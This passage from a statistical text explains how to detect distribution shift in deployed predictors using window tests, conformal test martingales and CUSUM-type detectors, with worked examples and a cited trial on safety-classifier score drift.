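All these alarm levels assume a single test. An operator who tests at the 5% level every day will soon get a false alarm. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% after ten tests and 99.4% after 100. Testing at the 1% level only delays this, since a year of daily tests still has a 97% chance of a false alarm.

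Repeated tests on a sliding window aren't independent, because two consecutive windows of 100 scores share 99 of them. Their results are nearly the same, so false alarms build up more slowly than the formula implies. But a stream of 10,000 scores still contains 100 windows with no scores in common, and testing those alone makes a false alarm almost certain at the 5% level.

Repeated testing also invalidates tests that use all the data so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated draws that equal 1 with probability 0.6 and computed a standard lower confidence bound for the mean, which should exceed the true mean at most 10% of the time. The bound met that limit when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as data arrived, up to 1,000 draws, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%. Such a bound is certain to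 fail eventually if it is recomputed indefinitely, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that a running average will eventually stray from the mean by any fixed number of standard errors.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two schedules for dividing a total error of δ. The first gives look i a share of δ/2^i, and the second gives it 6δ/(π²i²), which shrinks more slowly. With δ = 10%, the twentieth look gets about 1 in 10 million under the first schedule and 1 in 6,600 under the second. Both schedules control the false alarm rate, but they make the test far less sensitive because they count each look as a fresh chance of error, even though most of the data are the same as before. A bound designed for continuous monitoring was tighter than both and kept its error below 10%.

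### Setting the alarm level by simulation

The usual repair for a sliding window is to find out how high the statistic climbs when nothing is wrong:

1. Collect data from before any shift, separate from the reference scores.
2. Arrange them into many streams, each as long as the period to be monitored, and run the complete monitor on each.
3. Record the highest value that the statistic reaches in each stream.
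4. Set the alarm level at a high percentile of these maxima. At the 97th percentile, about 3% of unshifted streams will cause an alarm.

The simulation accounts for the overlap between windows, since the simulated windows overlap in the same way. But the 3% chance of a false alarm applies only to a stream of the simulated length. If the simulated streams have 500 observations and the operator monitors 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 1 − 0.97^20, or 46%.

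The other weakness is noise, because the threshold is a high percentile of only a few maxima. Suppose the operator runs 50 independent streams and uses the second-highest maximum as the threshold. The actual false alarm rate then follows a Beta(2, 49) distribution, by the same reasoning as for training-conditional coverage. Its mean is 3.9%, but the middle 90% of the distribution runs from 0.7% to 9.1%. With 1,000 streams and the 30th-highest maximum, the range narrows to about 2.2% to 3.9%. But 1,000 separate streams of 500 observations each require half a million observations, and drawing overlapping streams from a smaller pool brings back some of the noise.

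If the scores are independent and have no ties, an operator can set the alarm level for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor without real data. The statistic then depends only on the scores' ranks throughout the stream, so the operator can simulate scores with uniform random numbers and compute the alarm level for the chosen n, m and stream length. The resulting false alarm rate is correct on average over calibration sets. If traffic is correlated or scores are heavily tied, this method is invalid, and the operator needs realistic streams to set the level.

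### A trial on four safety classifiers

Leong tested this kind of monitor on four safety classifiers, models that estimate the probability that a prompt to a chatbot is harmful. The monitor applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to those probabilities, so it needed no labels. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered collections, which included paraphrases and prompts in mixed language. The reference was the first 100 or 200 probabilities in the stream, and the window was the same size. Leong set each alarm level at the 97th percentile of the statistic's maxima from 50 unshifted streams.

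Leong's experiment had 800 runs, one for each combination of four classifiers, five collections, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Leong counted a run as a success if the first alarm came after the shift and there was no alarm in a paired control stream without a shift. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) succeeded. The monitor never missed a shift, and all 106 failures were due to false alarms. In 68 runs there was an alarm before the shift, and in 45 there was one in the control stream, with seven runs having both. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm came on average 39.7 prompts after the shift, when shifted prompts filled about 40% of the window.

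| Classifier | Mean delay across the five collections | Alarm in control stream | Alarm before the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 24 to 37 prompts | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| Text-Moderation | 25 to 35 | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28 to 94 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 28 to 86 | 8.0% | 7.5% |

The control figures are not an independent check, because every control stream contained the same 500 prompts, and so did one of the 50 calibration streams. The last column is better evidence, because the prompts before the shift came from a separate pool. All four of its rates are above the intended 3%, and Text-Moderation's rate is four times its rate in the controls. Noise in the alarm levels could account for much of the spread between classifiers, but Leong did not test this.

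These rates also cover only short periods. The monitor could not raise an alarm until it had seen twice as many prompts as the window holds, so at most 300 prompts in each control stream could trigger one. Over ten independent stretches of that length, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18% for Text-Moderation and 63% for DeBERTa, even at the rates in the controls.

The detection rate is hard to generalize to ordinary drift because the altered prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless. A working safety classifier scores these two groups differently, so an alarm may only mean that the classifier is working. Leong describes the result as detecting a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who has since corrected it in 19 places. One correction fixed code that overstated the statistic when scores were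 tied, which is common because many harmless prompts score close to zero. This fix changed the time of the alarm in 92 runs but changed the number of successes by only one.

Leong also ran the DeBERTa monitor on harmless traffic from five sources, including general chat, code and creative writing. False alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because the mixture had a different distribution of scores from the uniform traffic used to set the alarm level. Resetting the level on a representative sample reduced them to 2.6%. In a separate test, Leong enlarged the reference from 100 scores to 500, which allowed the alarm level to fall from 0.292 to 0.187. When the share of shifted prompts rose gradually to 30% of traffic, the monitor detected the shift in four of ten streams with the small reference and in all ten with the large one. An operator should therefore use the whole calibration set as the reference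 if it resembles current traffic.

Leong also tried maximum mean discrepancy on the embeddings, which detected the shift in all 120 streams tested, at the first window made up entirely of shifted prompts. Leong didn't run it on partly shifted windows, so its delay can't be compared with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor's. The false alarm rates, between 0% and 10%, come from only 30 unshifted windows per classifier.

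### Shifts that affect a small share of the traffic

A window test is especially poor at detecting a persistent shift that affects only a small share of observations. If a share p of the new scores comes from a different distribution, the gap between the old and new score distributions is at most p. With 4% contamination, the gap is at most 0.04, far below the single-test alarm level of 0.142 for a window of 100 and further still below the higher level that repeated testing requires. Waiting doesn't help, because old scores leave the window as new ones enter, so evidence doesn't accumulate.

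In Leong's simulation of this case, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor with a window of 100 detected the shift in at least 80% of streams only when about 20% of the traffic was shifted, and it then took 365 prompts on average. A cumulative-sum statistic (CUSUM), which adds up small deviations over the stream, detected the shift after about 930 prompts when only 4% of the traffic was shifted, as did a moving average that gives old observations gradually less weight. With 12% shifted traffic, CUSUM took 88 prompts, while the window monitor detected the shift in only 55% of streams and took 1,421 prompts.

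The conditions were favourable, since the shifted scores came from a fitted normal curve instead of real prompts and every detector started at the moment of the shift. There were also only 20 shifted streams for each level of contamination. The false alarm rates differed, at 8% for the window monitor, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for the moving average. This slightly favoured the window monitor, but it still came last. On the mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms on practically every stream in one run and on 6.6% in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results and does not claim that CUSUM would be reliable on such traffic.

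## Accumulating evidence with conformal test martingales

A window test loses evidence when old scores leave the window. A conformal test martingale keeps all of it in one number, the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets with each new score that the distribution has changed. While the distribution stays the same, the bets are fair and the gambler has little chance of ever becoming rich. A large capital is therefore evidence of a shift, and the operator can check it after every score without correcting for repeated looks. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues proposed the method in 2003, and the version described here comes from *Retrain or not retrain* by Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021).

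### Ranking each new score

When the n-th score arrives, the operator ranks it among all n scores so far, including itself. Its conformal p-value is

p = (number of smaller scores + θ × number of equal scores) / n

where θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The equal scores include the new one, so without ties p is the number of smaller scores plus θ, divided by n. An unusually large score gives a p-value near 1. Some papers count larger scores instead, which turns p into 1 − p and makes no real difference.

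*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) generalises the method to weighted p-values and also describes prediction sets in terms of p-values. A set contains the labels whose p-values would not be too extreme, so a predictor with a 90% target misses the true label roughly when that label's p-value exceeds 0.9.

If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Uniformity follows from the rank argument behind conformal prediction. Independence is more surprising, because each p-value depends on all the earlier scores. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives a short proof. When scores are inserted one at a time into a sorted list, the first has one possible position, the second has two, and so on. Six scores can therefore be inserted in 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 720 ways, each leading to a different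 final order. If all 720 orders are equally likely, so are the sequences of positions, which makes each position uniform and independent of the others. θ then spreads each position evenly over an interval of width 1/n.

### Six bets by hand

The gambler bets by choosing a betting function f, and each p-value p multiplies the capital by f(p). The function must never be negative, and its average over [0, 1] must be 1, which makes the bet fair when p is uniform. Vovk and colleagues use f(p) = 1 + e(p − 0.5). If e is positive, the gambler gains when p is above 0.5. If e is negative, the gambler gains when p is below 0.5, and e = 0 means not betting.

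Here are six scores with e = 1 throughout, starting from a capital of 1:

| Score | Smaller scores so far | θ | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.98 |
| 1.9 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| 2.3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 1.95 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 2.34 |

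The first p-value is purely random because there is no other score to compare the first one with. The last three scores are large, and the capital more than doubles. With e = −1, the capital would have fallen to 0.21.

The gambler can change e from one score to the next, but only based on past p-values. Knowing the scores themselves would not help, because a capital process that may depend on the full data and is still fair under exchangeability must stay constant, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes.

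### Why the capital rarely reaches 100

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. With uniform p-values the capital is a martingale, so its expected value is 1 at any fixed time. If the gambler stops betting once the capital reaches 100, the game is still fair and the expected capital is still 1. The streams that reach 100 contribute at least 100 times their probability to that expectation, and the other streams can't offset this because capital is never negative, so the probability of reaching 100 is at most 1/100.

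The chance of ever reaching a capital of c is at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality. An operator who sets the alarm level at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm, however long the stream runs. The simulated alarm levels for window tests limited false alarms only up to the length of the simulated streams.

### The Simple Jumper

Ville's inequality holds for any betting strategy, but the speed of detection depends on choosing e well, and the operator doesn't know in advance which way the p-values will move. Vovk and colleagues use a strategy called the Simple Jumper, which splits the initial capital equally among three accounts with e = −1, 0 and 1. Each round has two steps:

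1. Every account pays 1% of its capital into a pool, and the gambler divides the pool equally among the three.
2. Each account bets with its own e. The total of the three is the new capital.

An account with the right bet soon holds most of the money. The pool keeps a little money in the others so the strategy can change direction later. Over the six scores above, the Simple Jumper ends with 1.18, about two thirds of it in the account with e = 1.

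In the running example, the mean p-value rises from 0.5 to 0.626 when the standard deviation goes from 1 to 1.5, assuming a large reference set. A bet with e = 1 then raises the logarithm of the capital by an average of 0.074 per label. This is a third of the 0.22 that a bettor who knew both distributions could gain, and no other value of e gains much more. The Simple Jumper needs about 85 labels to reach a capital of 100, while that bettor needs 21.

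A straight-line betting function wastes information because it can gain only if the mean p-value moves away from 0.5. *Betting on Moments* extends the jumper strategy to further moments of the p-values. The open-source library MAPIE offers another option, a "plug-in" martingale that estimates the density of past p-values and bets on the estimate. According to MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, the plug-in martingale can react to more kinds of departure than the jumper but needs a warm-up period.

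### The choice of score decides what the gambler can detect

The martingale tests whether one chosen score has kept its distribution. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves that, for independent observations, a shift that leaves this distribution unchanged also leaves the p-values independent and uniform. No betting strategy can then gain anything. The score doesn't have to be the one the predictor uses, and Vovk and colleagues compared several scores.

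The signed residual y − f(x) detects bias. If a temperature forecast goes from two degrees too warm to two degrees too cold, the signed residuals rise and the p-values cluster near 1, even though the absolute residuals and the coverage do not change.

The running example is the reverse case. When residuals spread out symmetrically, the absolute ones grow, but the signed ones move towards the top and bottom of the ranking equally often. Their mean p-value stays at 0.5, so a straight-line bet gains nothing even though coverage falls to 72.7%. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, simulated the same increase in standard deviation, from 1 to 1.5, using 1,000 calibration values. Three methods that bet on the mean rank, including a standard conformal test martingale, almost never detected the change within 1,000 new values, while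 betting on the distance from the middle rank detected it nearly every time.

The distance from an input to the nearest training input needs no labels, so it has the same strengths and limits as any other input monitor.

Vovk and colleagues tested these scores on a wine dataset by training models to predict quality ratings of white wines and then switching to red. With random forests and signed residuals, capital reached about 10⁷⁰. Capital grew more slowly with absolute residuals, and the distance to the nearest input gave the fastest alarms, although it ignores the ratings. Of the four kinds of model they tried, the neural network lost the most accuracy on red wines, and capital grew fastest with its signed residuals.

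For intervals f(x) ± q, the absolute residual is the natural score to monitor, because coverage depends only on it. The signed residual is a useful second score, since a growing bias often shows up there first. With an alarm level of 100 for each, the chance of ever having a false alarm from either is at most 2%. Raising both levels to 200 brings this bound back to 1%.

### Capital shrinks while nothing happens

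The bets are fair, yet a gambler who keeps betting on uniform p-values will almost certainly lose nearly everything. With e = 1, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6, so one of each leaves 84% of the capital. The expected capital stays at 1 only because the capital grows enormously on a tiny share of streams.

Vovk and colleagues measured this loss by running the Simple Jumper on 100,000 simulated streams, each of a million uniform p-values. The median final capital was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. Their result applies to any exchangeable dataset, because the capital has the same distribution for all of them (*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, 2026).

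The gambler's wealth shrinks by a factor of about 50 for every 1,000 quiet scores. If the shift in the running example comes after 10,000 quiet scores, the gambler needs about 600 extra labels to win back a factor of about 10¹⁷ before starting to approach 100.

It helps not to bet (e = 0) while processing the calibration scores, so that they enter the reference set without changing the martingale's value, but this only postpones the problem. CUSUM and the related Shiryaev-Roberts statistic go further by measuring growth from a later starting point, but their guarantee against false alarms is weaker.

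### New data become the new normal

After the shift, each new score still joins the reference set, so later scores are compared with a mixture of pre-shift and post-shift scores and look less and less unusual. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. In their plot of a stream with a shift at step 300, the average p-value jumps and then drifts back towards 0.5. In the wine data, one of the three martingales based on absolute residuals and random forests stopped growing after roughly 900 red wines.

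In the running example, the mean p-value is 0.5 + 0.126 × N/(N + k), where N is the number of scores from before the shift and k the number from after it, so it moves back towards 0.5 as new scores accumulate. If N = 100, it starts at 0.626 and falls to 0.563 after 100 new scores and 0.513 after 900. The gain in log capital is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from 0.5, so after 900 new scores it is only about a hundredth of what it was. Over an endless stream, these gains add up to about what N new scores would have contributed if they had been compared only with scores from before the shift. For N = 50 the total is around 4, but a capital of 100 requires a log capital of 4.6, so the gambler may never reach it, no matter how many labels arrive.

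When N = 0, the shift precedes the first score, so the stream is exchangeable and there is nothing to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran 50 conformal test martingales on a classifier in this situation, and none grew, even though the shift was harmful. When the shift came a little later, only a small fraction detected it, although accuracy had dropped by more than 10%. The calibration scores should therefore go at the start of the stream. With 1,000 calibration scores, contamination hardly matters if the shift is large, because the alarm comes long before the new scores make up much of the set.

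### Why freezing the calibration set breaks the guarantee

Shaer and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by keeping the calibration set fixed and ranking each new score only among its n scores. Without any other change, this produced too many false alarms, especially with small calibration sets.

All the p-values are now computed from the same calibration set, so its sampling error affects all of them. If the calibration scores happen to be a little low, later scores all tend to rank a little high. Each p-value is still nearly uniform on average over possible calibration sets, but the p-values are not uniform given the set actually drawn, for the same reason that training-conditional coverage differs from 90%.

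Applying the true distribution function to each calibration score gives n uniform numbers. Given these, a new score's mean p-value is one minus their average. That average has a standard deviation of 1/√(12n), so with 100 calibration scores, the mean p-value typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.03.

A gambler can exploit this bias. If the mean is off by m, the best e is about 12m, and the log capital grows by about 6m² per score. For m = 0.029, e is 0.35 and the log capital grows by 0.005 per score. Since the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, the capital reaches 100 after about 920 scores even without any shift. In general, with n calibration scores, the log capital grows by about 1/(2n) per score, so the false alarm comes after about 9.2n scores, or 9,200 when n = 1,000.

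This gambler knows the best e, but an adaptive strategy can learn it from past p-values and will reach the same result somewhat later. Cruder bets, such as fixing e at 1 or at −1, are not safe either. With 100 calibration scores, they usually lose money, but for about one calibration set in seven, the wealth from one of the two grows without limit.

### Two ways to keep a fixed reference set

Shaer and colleagues account for the uncertainty by subtracting |e|ε from the betting factor, which becomes 1 + e(p − 0.5) − |e|ε. Here ε bounds the gap between the calibration scores' empirical distribution function and the true one. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), a bound that fails for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. If the bound holds for the calibration set used, the expected capital can't grow without a shift, so Ville's inequality applies again.

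The penalty is large when the calibration set is small. With δ = 5%, ε is 0.136 for 100 calibration scores and 0.043 for 1,000. In the running example, the mean p-value moves by only 0.126. With 100 scores the penalty exceeds this change, so the capital doesn't grow even after the shift. It needs at least 117 scores to grow. Shaer and colleagues recommend the method for reference sets of reasonable size, such as more than 500, where it was faster than standard martingales in their experiments.

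The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it excludes unlucky calibration sets, which can raise the overall chance of a false alarm. With an alarm level of 100 and δ = 5%, that chance can be almost 6%. Some exception of this kind is unavoidable. Kuang and Xia prove that any method that keeps the false alarm probability below α for every distribution and every calibration set detects any given shift with probability at most α.

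They avoid the penalty by working out exactly how the ranks depend on one another. The n calibration scores divide the line into n + 1 gaps. Without a shift, the first new score is equally likely to fall in any gap. If it falls in the top gap, that gap is probably wider than average, so the next score is more likely to fall there too. After t − 1 new scores, the chance that the next falls in a gap already containing N of them is (1 + N)/(n + t). With four calibration scores, the chance of falling in the top gap starts at 1/5 and rises to 2/6 after one score has landed there and to 3/7 after two in a row.

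The gambler now bets against these changing probabilities instead of the uniform distribution. The game is exactly fair when averaged over calibration sets, and the chance of ever reaching 100 is again at most 1%, with no δ. Kuang and Xia tested this on the most heavily corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, an existing dataset of altered CIFAR-10 images, with a classifier's uncertainty as the score. They counted how many images each method needed to reach 80% detection with a 5% false alarm limit:

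| Calibration images | Kuang and Xia | Standard martingale | Shaer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The differences were smaller with 1,000 calibration values and simulated shifts in the mean, where their method needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the penalised one.

However, the exact method still dilutes the evidence. The probabilities adapt to what has already arrived, so the expected payoff shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), much as it does with a growing reference set. The deeper reason is that the operator can learn everything about the new distribution from an endless stream, but nothing more about the old one. Kuang and Xia use this to bound the detection probability of every method that controls false alarms for all distributions. For 20 calibration values from a normal distribution,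 a shift of half a standard deviation and a 5% false alarm limit, this probability can't exceed 72%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Neither method stops capital from shrinking before a late shift, and the penalty makes this worse because it applies to every bet, win or lose. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found that the median delay of Shaer and colleagues' detector grew about ninefold when 4,000 observations preceded the shift. Their remedy divides the initial capital among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time. The gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing, and the only drawback is that this gambler's share of the capital was small.

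When a shift follows t quiet scores, the loss in log capital is ln t plus a much smaller term. After 10,000 scores, ln t is 9.2, while the Simple Jumper typically loses 40. Liu and colleagues prove that any method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm must have a delay of at least order ln t. In their experiments, the new detector was two to five times faster than the existing ones after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations.

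### Against detectors that know the distributions

In *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) measured how much detection speed a conformal test martingale loses by assuming only exchangeability. They simulated normal observations with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then raised the mean to 1, 1.5 or 2 after 100 or 200 observations. They used a separate set of 200 observations to compute the scores, but still ranked each new score against the growing set. To limit the martingale's decline, they reset its logarithm to zero whenever it fell below zero. With these resets, Ville's inequality no longer bounds the probability of a false alarm, so they compared methods at equal false alarm rates in simulation.

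One of their scores was the average distance to the seven nearest points in the separate set. The other was a likelihood ratio that assumed normal data and a new mean somewhere around 1. The rivals were CUSUM with full knowledge of both distributions, and an "oracle" CUSUM that knew the data were normal with standard deviation 1 but had to learn both means. These are the mean delays for a change after 100 observations, with a 5% chance of a false alarm before it:

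| New mean | CUSUM, both distributions known | Martingale, likelihood-ratio score | Martingale, nearest-neighbour score | Oracle CUSUM, means unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 61.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 10.1 |

Volkhonskiy and colleagues call the martingales comparable to the optimal detectors. The martingales took 2.2 to 2.5 times as long as those detectors to detect a shift when they used the likelihood-ratio score, and 2.7 to 5.7 times as long when they used nearest neighbours. The extra delay was a few observations for a large shift and almost 30 for the smallest.

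The martingales' win over the oracle is less impressive because they had information about the change that the oracle lacked. Volkhonskiy and colleagues had fitted the betting function in advance to a sample stream in which the mean rose from 0 to 1, and the likelihood-ratio score also favoured a new mean near 1. The oracle had no information about the direction of the change and only 100 observations for estimating the old mean. When the change came after 200 observations, the oracle's delay for a new mean of 1 fell from 61.6 to 37.8.

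The choice of betting function mattered more than anything else in these experiments. For a new mean of 1 and the likelihood-ratio score, a mixture of bets that Vovk and colleagues proposed in 2003 took 132.6 observations on average to detect the change. Estimating the density from the last 100 p-values reduced this to 33.1. The crudest function multiplied the capital by 1.5 if the p-value was on the unusual side of 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. It took 14.0 observations, slightly fewer than the function fitted in advance. An operator who knows which direction of change is harmful can therefore do well with a simple one-sided bet. For example, absolute residuals can hurt coverage only by growing.

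## Setting the alarm: false alarms against detection delay

Raising an alarm when a test martingale reaches 100 keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm below 1%. Factory quality control, where change detection began, usually uses a looser guarantee based on the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. An operator who sets it to 10,000 accepts about one false alarm per 10,000 labels.

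A detector cannot have both a finite average run length and a chance below one of ever raising a false alarm. If that chance is below one, some unshifted streams never produce an alarm, which makes the average run length infinite. Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits a predictor whose withdrawal would mean months of work. Most operators can check an alarm by labelling fifty cases, so they can accept an occasional false alarm in exchange for faster detection.

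### The price of never being wrong

Suppose the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below 1%. The chances for separate stretches of the stream add up, so their total must stay below 1%. Between observations 10,000 and 20,000 there are 100 stretches of 100 observations, and on average each can have at most a 0.01% chance of a false alarm. Between observations 1 million and 2 million, the average limit is a hundred times smaller. A later shift therefore takes stronger evidence to detect, which lengthens the delay. Liu and colleagues proved that the delay must grow at least as fast as ln t, where t is the number of observations before the shift. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the worst-case delay is therefore unbounded.

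A logarithmic delay is modest, but an ordinary test martingale can take much longer to detect a shift. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* gives an example in which each p-value p multiplies the capital by exp(p − 0.5 − 0.041). Before the shift, p is uniform and the log capital falls by 0.041 per observation on average. After the shift, it can rise by at most 0.459 per observation, even if every p-value equals 1. Recovering the losses therefore takes at least 9% as many observations as came before the shift, or 900 after 10,000.

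### CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts

The solution is to stop counting losses from before the shift. Let Sₙ be the capital of a test martingale after n observations. Suppose a new gambler arrives before each observation with a capital of 1 and, from then on, copies the original gambler's bets in proportion to their capital. The gambler who arrived just after observation i now holds Sₙ/Sᵢ.

- CUSUM is the wealth of the richest of these gamblers, the maximum of Sₙ/Sᵢ over all i below n.
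- The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic is their total wealth, the sum of Sₙ/Sᵢ over all i below n.

Neither requires a record of every gambler. If L is the factor by which the latest bet multiplies the capital, the new CUSUM value is L × max(old value, 1), and the new Shiryaev-Roberts value is L × (old value + 1). Both start at 0. These are the values for the six bets worked out by hand earlier:

| Factor | Capital | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
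|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.38 |
| 1.35 | 0.98 | 1.35 | 3.21 |
| 1.37 | 1.35 | 1.85 | 5.77 |
| 1.45 | 1.95 | 2.68 | 9.81 |
| 1.20 | 2.34 | 3.22 | 12.98 |

The richest gambler arrived just before the third bet and so avoided the loss on the second. Software should use these update rules instead of dividing stored capitals, because the capital can become too small for the computer to represent. Vovk and colleagues found that dividing stored capitals failed for this reason shortly before the 200,000th quiet observation.

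An alarm level of c on either statistic gives an average run length of at least c. Without a shift the bets are fair, so the expected total wealth grows only by the 1 unit that a new gambler brings with each observation. The expected total wealth at the alarm therefore equals the expected number of observations up to then. The total wealth at the alarm is at least c, so the expected number of observations is too. CUSUM never exceeds the total wealth, so its alarm at the same level can't come earlier.

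A detector can have a long average run length and still raise frequent early false alarms. For example, one that raises an alarm at once half the time and otherwise waits for 20,000 observations has an average run length of about 10,000. The wealth argument rules this out for CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts. After m observations without a shift, the gamblers have brought in a total of only m, so the chance of a false alarm by then is at most m/c. With the alarm level c set to 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 observations is at most 10%.

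The operator can restart the statistic at 0 after each alarm, as in the conformal CUSUM defined in *Testing randomness* (2019). Vovk and colleagues cite a proof that the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure raises at most one false alarm per c observations in the long run.

Restarting solves the problem of lost capital, but the new gamblers inherit the original gambler's current bets. Suppose the original gambler splits the capital between two fixed bets, and the one that would profit from the shift loses money faster during the quiet period. After 10,000 quiet observations, that bet holds almost none of the remaining capital, and every new gambler starts with the same lopsided split. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* proves that the delay of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts can then grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period. It fixes this by giving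 each new gambler a fresh split. The Simple Jumper largely avoids the problem because its pool puts at least 1/300 of the capital into each account in every round, so switching bets reduces log capital by at most ln 300, or about 5.7.

### How fast any detector can be

Gary Lorden proposed in 1971 to judge a detector by its worst-case delay, meaning the average delay for the worst possible time of the shift and the most unfavourable data before it. He proved that, for long average run lengths γ, no detector can do much better than

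delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. D is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the shift. Roughly speaking, a detector that gives a false alarm only once in γ observations has to wait for odds of γ to 1, and at D per observation that takes ln γ / D observations.

If both distributions are known, CUSUM with bets equal to the likelihood ratio has the smallest worst-case delay. Volkhonskiy and colleagues credit this result to Lorden, Moustakides and Ritov. An operator rarely knows the new distribution, however. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* describes a detector that learns its bets from recent ranks and still reaches a delay of ln γ / D in the limit. The theorem requires that plenty of data accumulate before the shift, though, and the paper's simulations use a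 simpler version of the detector with a fixed score.

### The running example at a run length of 10,000

For normal residuals whose standard deviation rises from 1 to σ, D is (σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/2. At σ = 1.5 this is 0.220, and ln 10,000 is 9.21, so the formula gives a delay of 42 labels. For the coverage record, D compares a miss rate of 27.3% with one of 10%, and the delay is 78 labels.

A rise to σ = 1.1 is much harder to detect. Coverage falls only to 86.5%, and detection using full scores takes about 950 labels. The table also gives the number of misses during the delay beyond the 10% that the operator has accepted.

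| New standard deviation | Signal | D per label | Delay, ln 10,000 / D | Excess misses | Upper bound on delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Scores | 0.220 | 42 | 7 | 59 |
| 1.5 | Coverage record | 0.119 | 78 | 13 | 99 |
| 1.1 | Scores | 0.0097 | 950 | 33 | 1,190 |
| 1.1 | Coverage record | 0.0061 | 1,500 | 52 | 1,850 |

The milder shift causes more excess misses before the alarm. Its increase in σ is a fifth as large, which cuts the excess miss rate to about a fifth, from 17.3 to 3.5 points, but cuts D to less than a twentieth.

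The last column gives an upper bound on the worst-case average delay of a detector that knows both distributions and uses an alarm level of c = 10,000. The bound, from Shin and colleagues, is ln c / D + V/D² + 1, where V is the variance of the log-likelihood ratio after the shift.

Lorden's formula is exact only in the limit of long run lengths, and 10,000 is not long for a weak shift. CUSUM's true run length can be far above its alarm level, so an operator who knows both distributions can lower the level until the run length is 10,000. For σ = 1.1, the usual Brownian motion approximation of the log-likelihood ratio then gives a delay of about 370 labels. The earlier figure of 950 is roughly the delay if the operator leaves the alarm level at 10,000.

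A detector built without knowledge of the new distribution is slower. At σ = 1.5, the Simple Jumper gains 0.074 in log capital per label, so its capital takes roughly 125 labels to grow by a factor of 10,000. In that time the predictor makes about 21 excess misses instead of 7.

### Labels that come late or seldom

All these delays are measured in labels, but the damage depends on the number of predictions. For the operator who issues 200 predictions a day and waits 30 days for each label, 6,000 predictions go out before the first post-shift label arrives, and at σ = 1.5 they include about 1,040 excess misses. Waiting for 42 more labels adds 7 excess misses, and waiting for 78 adds 13. The choice of signal or alarm level therefore hardly matters here, and only getting some labels sooner would help much.

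If labels arrive promptly but for only one prediction in twenty, each label in the detection delay corresponds to 20 predictions. Monitoring scores is worthwhile in this case, because it raises the alarm after 840 predictions and 145 excess misses, compared with 1,560 predictions and 270 excess misses when monitoring the coverage record.

The run length also needs converting into time. With a run length of 10,000 labels, a false alarm occurs about every 50 days at 200 labels a day, and once in nearly three years at ten a day.

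A longer run length γ adds little delay when the shift is large. Multiplying γ by ten adds ln 10 / D labels to the delay, which is 10 labels and fewer than two excess misses at σ = 1.5, but 240 labels at σ = 1.1. To choose γ, suppose a false alarm is as bad as F excess misses, shifts come once every N labels, and each shift raises the miss rate by r. Between one shift and the next, false alarms are equivalent to about F × N/γ excess misses, and the delay adds about r × ln γ / D. The sum is smallest at γ = F × N × D/r. At σ = 1.5, D/r is 1.27, so if a false alarm is as bad as 20 excess misses, the run length should be about 25 times the usual gap between shifts.

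### From white wine to red

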